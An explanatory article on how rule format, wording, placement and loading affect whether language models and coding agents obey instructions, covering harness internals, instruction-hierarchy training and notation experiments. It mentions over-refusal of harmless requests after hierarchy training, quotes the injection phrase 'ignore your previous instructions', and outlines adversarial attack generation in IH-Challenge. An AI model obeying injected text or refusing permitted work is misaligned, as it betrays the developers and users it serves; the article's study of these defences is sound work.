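# Does the format of a rule change whether language models obey it?

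## How a written rule reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the people who deploy one steer it largely by writing instructions to it. A company may tell its support assistant never to quote a price. A programmer may tell a coding assistant to run the tests before every commit (a saved, labelled set of changes to the code). Such instructions are rules because they apply every time the situation arises, not just once. Models follow most rules and break some. People have tried to get models to follow them more often by changing how the rules look on the page, with Markdown lists, tables, configuration syntax or capital letters, or by moving them to a special file. Experiments are needed to tell whether any of this changes what the model does. "Format" covers several different things, which are easiest to tell apart by following one rule from the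 file where somebody typed it to the text that the model works from.

Coding agents are a useful example because researchers have recorded what goes into them. A coding agent combines a model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Many software projects keep an instruction file for these agents, a text file of rules and project facts with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Testing is the most common subject, so "Run the tests before every commit" is a very ordinary rule. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found test procedures in 75.9% of the instruction files whose content they classified.

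### One text, divided into messages

A language model produces each reply from a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words and pieces of words. A project's rule can affect the reply only if the rule's text is in that sequence. Application developers supply the input as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds instructions from whoever built the application, and a user message holds what the person typed. An assistant message holds one of the model's earlier replies, and a tool message holds the result of an action, such as the contents of a file the model opened. OpenAI's interface also has a developer role, which ranks between system and user. The provider's server then turns the list into the single sequence of tokens.

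The program that builds the list is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. Bolin (2026) describes Codex's cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the list, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the list and sends the whole list again. The old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so a rule at the start stays there while file contents and test logs accumulate after it.

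The conversation cannot grow indefinitely because a model accepts a limited number of tokens. Past a threshold, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing the list of messages with a shorter substitute. What happens to a rule then depends on where it came from. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code re-reads the CLAUDE.md at the top of the project from disk after compaction and inserts it again. A rule that the user only typed into the conversation is not reloaded this way and can be lost.

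The user writes very little of the input. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. They ran every release in an empty folder, with no project instruction file, and gave it the same 21-character prompt. Claude Code 2.1.243 sent a request of 74,078 characters. The system prompt took up 9,517 of them (13%), the definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346, and the typed prompt made up 0.03%. Tool definitions also contain rules. One tool's description runs to 19,290 characters and limits the tool to cases where the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. A user who adds a rule about testing is therefore adding it to many instructions that somebody else wrote and that the user normally never sees.

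The roles also don't reliably show who wrote what. Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, both harnesses, add their own text to user messages. Both also sometimes insert the assistant message "Got it. Thanks for the context!", which no model produced.

### The same rule in Claude Code and in Codex CLI

Suppose a CLAUDE.md at the top of a project contains the line "Run the tests before every commit." When a session starts, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it and joins them, outermost first. It expands imports (an @ sign followed by a path inserts another file) and deletes HTML comments. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, it then delivers the result as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Claude Code loads files in subdirectories only when the agent works on something there. If the test rule were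 in `payments/CLAUDE.md`, it would not be in the model's input until the agent touched a file under `payments/`.

Claude Code also puts a preamble in front of the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the wording from version 2.1.302. The preamble begins with an order to adhere to the instructions below, then adds that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". A developer who wrote the test rule as a mild bullet point has therefore unknowingly sent it with this more forceful wording above it.

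Codex CLI looks for files named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads one global file from the user's Codex folder, then goes from the project's root down to the working directory, taking at most one file per directory, and joins the files with blank lines. It stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit, so a test rule beyond that point never reaches the model, however well it is written.

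The model then receives a system message, the tool definitions and a set of instructions that OpenAI ships for that particular model. A developer message follows, describing the sandbox, which files a command may write and whether it may use the network. The next user message contains the AGENTS.md text, another gives the working directory and the shell, and the typed request comes last. Xu and Wu, who ran Codex CLI 0.163.0, report that the AGENTS.md message opens with the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" and the project's path, and that an INSTRUCTIONS tag encloses the text. A test in the Codex source change *Update user instruction message format (#6010)* contains the same heading and tag. Codex has no equivalent of the capitals described earlier.

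Both harnesses send the rule under the user role, before the task, but with different surrounding text. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md directly. By default, it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or any directory above it. The same file can now reach two models with different text around it.

These details date from late 2026. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.335 on 3 December 2026, and its *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Codex CLI 0.170.0 on 18 November. Anthropic's current documentation confirms the user message after the system prompt, but not the text of the preamble. OpenAI's guide covers how Codex finds and merges the files, but not the role or the tag. Harness makers do revise such text. Paixão and colleagues found that, across the five agents, 29% of release-to-release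 updates changed some instruction or tool definition. Anyone who depends on the exact wrapper should capture a request from the version in use.

### Four things that "format" can mean

Before the test rule reaches the model, someone makes four separate choices about it. Notation is the surface syntax, which can be prose, plain lines, Markdown, a table, XML, JSON or YAML (a configuration syntax built from keys and values). Wording is the form of the sentence, such as a direct command or a prohibition. Placement is the part of the input that holds the rule. Loading is how and when the rule enters the input.

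| What varies | Versions of the test rule |
|---|---|
| Notation | The sentence "Run the tests before every commit."; the same sentence as a Markdown bullet; a table row with "before every commit" under *When* and "run the tests" under *Do*; the YAML line `before_every_commit: run the tests` |
| Wording | "Run the tests before every commit."; "Run the tests before every commit, because the main branch deploys automatically."; "If you are about to commit, run the tests first."; "Never commit without running the tests." |
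| Placement | In the system prompt; in the user's message; in the project file; in the description of the tool that makes commits; in the description of a skill |
| Loading | Typed with the request; read from a file at the start of the session; fetched later, when the agent opens a subdirectory or a skill |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions, such as a release checklist, that an agent opens only when the skill's short description seems to fit the task. A rule in the description is in the input from the start, but a rule in the skill's body is added only once the agent opens it.

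*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, distributes rules over the five places in the table's placement row. It allows a rule only where the rule's usual author could plausibly have put it. For example, a rule about naming branches fits a system prompt or a project file but makes no sense in a tool definition.

In practice the four tend to change together, which is why casual comparisons go wrong. Turning the test rule into `tests_before_commit: required` changes the notation, but it also removes the verb, so any difference in behaviour could come from the wording. Moving the rule from the chat into CLAUDE.md changes the loading and adds the preamble, while the role stays "user". Rewording can also change the requirement itself. Anthropic sensibly recommends "Run npm test before committing" over "Test your changes", but the longer version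 is a different rule because it specifies a command and a time that the shorter one leaves open. Anthropic also advises grouping instructions under Markdown headers and bullets, because it says Claude follows organised sections more easily than dense paragraphs. That claim is about notation itself, so testing it requires holding the other three constant.

### Configuration that the model reads, and configuration that the harness runs

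"Structured configuration" causes more confusion than any other phrase in this area, because it has two meanings with almost nothing in common. Here is the test rule as YAML:

```yaml
before_commit:
  run: tests
  required: true
```

No program parses these lines in CLAUDE.md or enforces `required: true`. The model receives them as text along with the rest of the file and may or may not act on them, as with an English sentence.

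A harness also has settings files, often in JSON or TOML, that the harness itself executes. Claude Code's hooks are an example: they are handlers, typically shell commands, that the harness runs at fixed events. A hook that fires before each tool call can look for `git commit`, run the test suite, and exit with code 2 if a test fails, whereupon the harness refuses the commit. The model need never see the hook. At most it receives the error message, so that it knows why the call failed. This is enforcement: a program outside the model blocks or reports a violation whatever the model decides. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends hooks and permission settings for anything that absolutely must not happen, since a model under pressure, deep into a long session, can fail to follow a written rule. (Two types of hook put the decision to a model after all. They fire without fail, but their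 verdict is a judgement.)

The same file can hold both settings that the harness acts on and instructions that the model reads, so the file's syntax doesn't show which kind a setting is. Claude Code's managed settings are in JSON and include `permissions.deny`, which the harness enforces, and `claudeMd`, which holds ordinary instruction text for the model. In Codex's `config.toml`, the harness acts on `project_doc_max_bytes` and never shows it to the model as a rule, but it copies the value of `developer_instructions` into a developer message.

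A rule file in Claude Code's `.claude/rules/` directory can contain both settings for the program and instructions for the model. The file may open with a few lines of YAML, called frontmatter, in which a `paths` field controls when the rule loads. Claude Code strips the frontmatter before loading the rest, and it ignores every field except `paths` without raising an error. If a developer writes `before_commit: run tests` in the frontmatter, the YAML is valid, but neither the program nor the model acts on the rule.

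So if a team moves a prohibition from a bullet point to `permissions.deny` and the violations stop, it has learned that blocking works, but not whether models obey JSON better than English.

### Following a rule and preferring one

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. System messages usually come above user messages, and user messages above tool output; Bolin gives the order of roles for Codex as system, developer, user, assistant. The ranking is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will open. It also affects material that isn't malicious. Xu and Wu say it is why agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file over the code that contradicts it, since the file arrives as an instruction and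 the code as tool output.

A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but most lapses involve no conflict. If CLAUDE.md contains the test rule and the user types "commit this now, skip the tests", the model has to choose between the two instructions, and committing without tests may be right. If the user types only "fix the login bug", nothing conflicts with the rule, so committing without tests is a failure. Huang and colleagues study the two cases separately, using a large panel to measure whether agents follow rules and a pilot to measure which source takes precedence. A model could follow a rule equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message when nothing contradicts it, yet always disregard it in a conflict if it is in one of those two places. Because both harnesses deliver the instruction file under the user role, a ranking of roles cannot by itself determine whether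 the file or the typed request takes precedence.

### Measuring obedience

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of occasions to follow a rule on which the model followed it. A session without a commit gives the model no occasion to follow the test rule, so it should be left out of the count. Otherwise, an agent that never commits would score perfectly. Huang and colleagues mark each rule in each run as passed, failed or not applicable, then divide the passes by the total of passes and failures. They mark each rule only once per run, so an agent that tests before three of its four commits receives a single mark for the test rule.

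People who deploy a model often care about a stricter measure, the all-rules rate, which is the share of responses or sessions in which the model followed every rule that applied. This rate falls quickly as rules are added. If twenty rules apply to a response and the model follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

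| Compliance rate for each rule | All-rules rate, 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To get all twenty right in 95% of responses, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the lapses all fell in the same one in twenty responses, the all-rules rate would be 95%. If every response broke exactly one of its twenty rules, the all-rules rate would be zero. Average compliance would be 95% in both cases, so an experiment that reports only the average leaves the all-rules rate open across that whole range. The best of the twelve models in *Harness-IF*, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 85.9% compliance. If its lapses were independent, it would complete a run with twenty applicable rules without a violation about 5% of the time.

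A compliance rate can also overstate a rule's effect. Claude Code's default instructions already include running tests before declaring work complete, so an agent may well test before it commits even without a project rule. An against-prior rule asks for something the model would not do without the rule. For example, in 492 of the 493 Claude Code releases that Paixão and colleagues captured, the description of the command-line tool instructs the model to credit Claude as co-author in commit messages. A project rule that forbids the credit has to overcome that default, so compliance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

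Huang and colleagues identified against-prior rules partly by observing what the agent did when the rule was withheld, and partly by their own judgement. All twelve models were less accurate on these rules than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, with a mean of 5.8. A language model judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

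The published gap also understates the difference between against-prior rules and the rest, because "all rules" includes the against-prior ones, which make up just over half of the verdicts. The average difference is roughly 12 points when against-prior rules are compared with the remaining rules alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on against-prior rules and, if its mix of verdicts was typical, about 94% on the rest. In a trial of Markdown against prose that used only those easier rules, the better format could raise the model's score by at most about six points.

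## Four views of what makes a model obey a rule

A developer whose agent keeps committing untested code could turn the testing rule into a bullet point, move it to a place with more authority, delete some of the rules around it, or have a program block untested commits. Each remedy follows from a different view of why models break rules, though many people hold more than one.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the handling of conflicting instructions into three steps, which helps in comparing the four views. A model has to identify the instructions that bear on its reply, resolve the conflict by the rank of their sources, and produce a reply that carries out the result. A model that commits untested code could have failed at any of these steps. It may have overlooked the rule to run the tests, put a lower-ranking instruction above it, or correctly worked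 out that it should run them and then committed anyway.

### Notation and organisation

A model has to find a rule before it can follow it. In a dense paragraph, the test rule may be half a sentence in the middle of an explanation of deployment. As a bullet under the heading "Before committing", it stands alone, and the heading shows when it applies. People who favour careful formatting therefore expect models to follow the bullet more often, even though both versions state the same rule.

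Research on older models gave good reason to take formatting seriously. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", its capital letters, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, none of which should make a difference. They tested models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. For each task they calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 points. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) did not remove the effect.

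These results show that format mattered, but not that any particular format is better. Formats that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, and Sclar and colleagues concluded that formats may not be inherently good or bad. Format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least two points.

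The choice between whole notations came a year later. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote the same prompts as plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Each prompt contained a persona, task instructions, examples, instructions about the output and the user's question. The words stayed the same while the structure and syntax changed. The team tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, and the best notation depended on both the model and the task:

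| Task | GPT-3.5-turbo: best and worst | GPT-4-32k: best and worst | GPT-4-1106-preview: best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | JSON 59.7; Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3; JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2; JSON 73.9 |
| HumanEval, writing code | JSON 59.8; plain text 40.2 | Plain text 76.2; JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6; plain text 82.9 |
| NER Finance, finding names in financial text | Plain text 37.2; YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.2; plain text 47.2 | YAML 53.8; plain text 49.3 |

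On HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo did best with JSON, but GPT-4-32k scored 54 points lower with JSON than with plain text. Scores for GPT-4-1106-preview, the newest of the four models, varied less with format. Its best and worst formats were never more than 15 points apart on any benchmark, and the gap on HumanEval was small enough that it could have been chance.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that are several generations old and measured whether a model got the right answer to a task, rather than whether it obeyed a standing rule. He and colleagues also changed the format of the entire prompt, including the examples and the question, so a model that failed to identify the question inside a JSON object would score badly even if it parsed every rule correctly.

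Anthropic's current advice is more modest. It favours headers and bullets over dense paragraphs specifically for instructions, but Anthropic gives no measurements, and the two documents it compares differ in several ways at once. The organised version groups related rules, puts each on its own line and adds Markdown symbols. A plain list with one sentence per line would keep most of the organisation without the symbols. So someone can believe that organisation helps without believing that Markdown does, and the advice doesn't rank Markdown above a table or YAML.

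### The authority of the source

Another view is that a model weighs a rule by who issued it. This view grew out of security research. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that many attacks succeeded because models gave text from strangers the same priority as instructions from the application's developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with access to everything. Their remedy was to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source.

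Training needed two kinds of example, because a model that ignored users would be useless. For compatible instructions, the OpenAI team split a compound request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines", and placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. This method, which they called context synthesis, teaches a model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher ones.

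For conflicting instructions, they did the reverse, which they called context ignorance. For example, a system message might forbid legal advice while the user's message tries to trick the model into giving some. They trained the model to give the answer it would have produced had it never seen the user's trick. Where that was impractical, they sampled answers until one obeyed the system message, or used a refusal if there was no sensible way to continue. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing as a conflict, so they trained it to ignore them all.

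The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a model that had received similar training without them. The hierarchy examples improved robustness to attack by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tried writing the ranking into the system message of a model without this training, which worked far less well. That comparison is probably the best evidence for this view, since it suggests that a source gets its authority much more from training than from a sentence claiming it.

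OpenAI has since published a much more detailed ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec that no message can override |
| System | Rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or sends in system messages |
| Developer | Messages from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models, and some defaults |
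| User | Messages from the end user, and some defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | The model's own messages, tool output, and quoted or untrusted text |

Only OpenAI sends system messages under this scheme, so what a company calls its "system prompt" normally has developer authority. The model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level replaces. Codex CLI sends both AGENTS.md and the typed request as user messages, with the request last, so a request to "commit this now, skip the tests" takes precedence over the test rule under the Spec. Anthropic describes no such tie-break for Claude Code's rule files, and its documentation warns that Claude may follow either rule when one in a user's personal folder contradicts one in the project.

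A rule's authority can also depend on its notation. Under OpenAI's Spec, YAML, JSON and XML count as quotation, like text in quotation marks, and quoted text has no authority by default, whichever message contains it. This is meant to let developers wrap untrusted material safely. But on a strict reading, a developer who writes the test rule as YAML in a developer message may have turned an instruction into data, unless they add ordinary text telling the model to follow the YAML. If OpenAI's models behave as the Spec describes, writing a rule in configuration syntax to make it more precise could weaken it.

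Instruction files also needed an exception. When an agent opens AGENTS.md with a file-reading tool, it receives the file as tool output, and the 2024 training taught models to disregard tool output that contained instructions. The October 2025 Spec says that a user who asks a coding assistant to build something implicitly gives authority to AGENTS files, README files and relevant comments in the code. It also says the model should consider where a file came from, and trust an AGENTS.md in the current directory more than a text file in a downloads folder. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the present order of levels to September 2025 and list no change to it in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

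OpenAI's reasons for ranking instructions go beyond security. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if models chose which instructions to follow based on what was good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. A ranking leaves more of those choices to developers and users. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind new versions and partly because models can generalise from their training in unintended ways.

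Later training data tried to make the ranking more reliable. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure for narrowing down the set of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the source ranked i-th from the top. Going down the ranking:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both sets of demands;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

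Suppose a system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for the word "kiwi". A JSON reply can contain "kiwi", so both demands stand. If a tool result then asks for plain prose with no JSON, no reply can satisfy it along with the others, and the model should ignore it. (Taken literally, the formula throws out everything a source asked for if any part conflicts, although the accompanying explanation discards only the conflicting instructions.)

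Guo and colleagues built each training task from a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The high-priority instructions are deliberately simple, such as including a given word or keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model fills the slot with an attack, tests whether the current version of the trained model resists it, and revises it until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. The trained model then answers the final attack several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the replies that pass the grader. Because the attacker always works against the latest version, the attacks get harder as the model improves. Other tasks involve requests that look forbidden but are allowed. In one, the model is given a password and told that it is not confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure.

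GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after this training. Its score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between a developer and a user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Training can clearly change which instruction a model follows in a conflict, but it is much less clear how rank affects the test rule when nobody objects to it. Under the formula, a compatible instruction applies in full whatever its rank, so moving the rule to the system prompt should change nothing. Anthropic, however, says that output styles, which are files that Claude Code inserts into the system prompt, carry more weight than the other ways of delivering instructions, and it doesn't limit this claim to conflicts.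 Rank matters under both versions of the authority view when a user says "skip the tests", but under Anthropic's version it could also matter when a user says only "fix the login bug".

### What the rule asks, and how much else the model must do

Formatting and rank may both matter less than what the rule requires. "Run the tests before every commit" calls for one familiar action at a recognisable moment. "Keep every function under twenty lines" applies throughout a long session, and the model may have to rewrite a sensible solution to comply. Putting the second rule in a bullet point or giving it a higher rank doesn't make it easier to follow. Rules that go against a model's habits are similarly difficult, and the twelve models in *Harness-IF* followed such rules less often.

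The design of IH-Challenge gives this view some support, although its purpose was to train the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues point out that a failure to respect rank can look exactly like a failure to follow an instruction at all. For example, an attacker could turn a short counting exercise into a count of thousands of words, and the model would break the system message's rule because the task had become too hard, whatever it had learned about authority. The team chose simple tasks to separate these explanations. People who see a model break a long or difficult rule in ordinary use can't separate them this way, and may blame the rule's position in the prompt when the real cause is its difficulty.

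A rule's precision is also part of its content. Anthropic says that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently, and it advises writing "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly." That edit changes the requirement, just as naming the test command did.

The other half of the argument concerns the number of rules. Anthropic suggests keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. Adding text to the system prompt, the most authoritative location, carries a similar risk. Anthropic says Claude generally follows instructions less strictly as their number grows, particularly when some contradict each other.

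Adding rules lowers the all-rules rate even if each rule's own compliance rate stays the same. The view under discussion makes the stronger claim that adding rules also makes the model worse at following the existing ones. If a file grew to twenty rules and each rule's compliance rate fell from 95% to 90% as a result, the all-rules rate would be 12% instead of 36%, assuming independent lapses. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it measures compliance with the same rule while the number of other rules changes. Anthropic's guidance contains no such measurements, so it is better evidence of what the company now recommends than of how large the effect is.

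Claude Code's import feature shows how this view differs from the case for organisation. A team can divide a 600-line CLAUDE.md into six files and import them all. The smaller files are easier for people to maintain, but Claude Code loads them together with the main one, so the model still receives all the same rules. If the problem is volume, the team should instead use rules that load only when the agent opens matching files, or move long procedures into skills. A session spent on documentation would then not include the rules for database changes.

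### Text as advice

The last view is that formatting, rank and brevity may all raise compliance, but none of them can raise it to 100%, because text can influence what the model does but can't enforce it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". It says Claude may break a rule it usually follows in circumstances that include long sessions, ambiguous situations and prompt injection.

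A small failure rate becomes serious when the model has many opportunities to fail. If an agent obeys the test rule on 99.9% of its commits, and its lapses are independent, the chance of at least one untested commit in a thousand is about 63%. That risk may be acceptable for a formatting preference, but not for a rule against deleting customer records, where one lapse could cause permanent damage.

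Researchers who train models to follow an instruction hierarchy don't claim to have solved this. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks and recommended other safeguards, such as asking a user to approve certain actions. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2% of the attempts by human testers who adapted their attacks to it, up from 63.8%. Because the testers were trying to make the model fail, this figure is weak evidence of how often it lapses in ordinary use, but a rule that protects something valuable has to withstand deliberate attacks too.

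Hooks and permission settings take the decision away from the model. Hooks can run required steps as well as block actions. For example, Anthropic recommends a hook that runs the formatter on every edited file, instead of a line asking Claude to remember it. Company administrators can also deploy managed settings that a developer's own configuration cannot override. A company-wide CLAUDE.md gives a weaker guarantee even before the model reads it, because a developer who turns off CLAUDE.md loading also turns off the company's file.

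OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its guidance on autonomy, which recommends recording the limits of an agent's task in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, so that the platform can validate and enforce them. Structured fields are clearly useful there because a program reads them.

Programs can enforce only what they can detect, though. A hook can check that the test suite passed, but it can't easily tell whether the tests are any good. A hook that searches commands for `git commit` will miss a commit made inside a script. A program can check almost nothing about a rule like "Explain your reasoning clearly to new contributors." Most instruction files contain some rules that a program can enforce and some that it can't, so even a team that enforces everything it can will depend on the model to follow the rest, and will still want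 to know which way of writing them works best.

### What each view predicts

The four views can be tested against each other by changing one thing at a time. Throughout the table below, the model and the meaning of the test rule stay the same.

| View | Reformatted | Reworded | Moved | Run in another harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation and organisation help | Compliance rises when the rule leaves a dense paragraph for an organised list | Little change if the layout stays the same | Little change unless the rule becomes harder to find | Little change if the layout survives |
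| The source's authority decides | No change, unless the new notation marks the rule as quoted data | No change | The higher-ranking source wins conflicts; on the broader version, compliance also rises without a conflict | Changes if the harness delivers the rule under another role |
| Content and quantity outweigh presentation | Little change | Little change, because the rule asks for the same thing | Little change, unless fewer other rules load with it | Changes if the harness adds more instructions or competing ones |
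| Text is only advice | Some violations remain | Some violations remain | Detectable violations stop only if the rule becomes a hook or permission setting | Written rules remain fallible, and the new harness needs its own enforcement |

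## Do Markdown, tables or configuration syntax work better than prose?

People who advise organising rules under headers and bullets assume that a model follows organised rules more often. Eliav (2026) tested this in *Prompt Design at Scale* by giving five models the same rules in four notations. Each model had to write a short essay while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Five rules appeared in every trial: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each remaining rule required or banned a particular word. A program checked every rule, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgement.

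The notations were Markdown, plain text, prose and a Markdown table. Plain text kept the line breaks of the Markdown version but dropped its symbols, while prose ran the content together in sentences. Comparing Markdown with plain text shows what the symbols add, and comparing plain text with prose shows roughly what the line breaks add. Eliav placed the rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message and ran 20 trials of every combination, for a total of 960 per model and 4,800 in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen, a model that anyone can download and run.

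### Markdown against plain text

The table gives each model's compliance rate with Markdown minus its rate with plain text, in percentage points.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
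| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

Markdown and plain text each did better in 15 of the 30 comparisons, and the average difference is about a hundredth of a point. Each comparison uses 40 responses per notation, and one garbled response can break many rules at once, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one notation works better.

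Line breaks made just as little difference for four of the five models. At 40 and 80 rules, their compliance with prose was within 1.1 points of their compliance with plain text, and their compliance with a table was within 2.5 points. This suggests that dense paragraphs alone don't make these models miss rules, but Eliav's paragraphs contained only rules. A rule in the middle of a long explanation of deployment may still be easier to miss, which the experiment did not test.

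Qwen 35B is one exception. It did better with plain text than with Markdown at every rule count except 10, and the gap grew to 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini Flash had a slightly larger gap in Markdown's favour at 80 rules, but it did better with plain text at the counts on either side, so the steady trend in Qwen 35B is more convincing. Qwen 27B barely shows this trend, so even two models from one family can differ.

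Gemini Flash showed the largest effect. Its compliance was 18.1 points lower with 40 rules in prose than with plain text, and 15.0 points lower with 80 rules in a table. Eliav read the affected responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private planning, where it checked a draft against the rules. Anyone deploying this version of Gemini Flash has good reason to avoid long blocks of rules in prose or tables. But failing to deliver an answer is a different fault from reading a rule in a paragraph and overlooking it.

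### Adding rules

The number of rules had a far larger effect than their notation. Each of these all-rules rates is based on 160 responses, combined across the four notations and both placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
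| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Some of this fall is inevitable. If Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, and its lapses were independent, its all-rules rate would have fallen from 93.8% to about 77% (0.938⁴), but it fell to 23.8%. The extra rules were also the easier kind, which only required or banned a word.

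Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five that appeared in every trial. This is cleaner evidence because the requirements of those five had not changed, so the surrounding rules must have made them harder to follow. The result supports the view that adding rules makes models less likely to follow the existing ones. Anthropic assumes this when it advises keeping instruction files short.

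The exact numbers won't carry over to a coding agent. Dozens of required words have to fit into an essay of fixed length, so they compete for space, unlike rules such as "run the tests" and "use 2-space indentation". Most rules in an instruction file also apply only occasionally, so a file with 80 rules may contain only ten that bear on the current task. Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt when roughly 40 rules apply at the same time, for example by splitting them across several turns or adding a separate validation step.

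### Finding a fact is a different job

Notation can matter a lot when a model has to find something in a long document. Eliav's second experiment used an invented encyclopedia of star systems, guilds and creatures, written in the same four notations, and asked questions such as the name of a system's star. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered almost perfectly in every notation. In the 128,000-token version, Claude Haiku answered 38.3% of the questions correctly from plain text and between 81.7% and 86.7% from the other three notations. But when the same model had to obey rules, it never scored more than 2.1 points higher with Markdown than with plain text.

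The best notation for finding facts also varied. In the 512,000-token version, Sonnet 5 answered 86.7% correctly from plain text and 66.7% from Markdown. Three-quarters of its wrong answers from Markdown were statements that it had too little information, so part of the gap reflects a tendency not to answer.

The same distinction applies to the large accuracy swings that Sclar and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, found in older models. Suppose a prompt contains the rule "answer with a single letter", and the model replies B when the correct answer is C. The model has followed the rule, but an accuracy score records only the wrong answer. If the model instead writes the correct answer in a full sentence, it has broken the rule but may still get credit, depending on how the scoring program parses replies.

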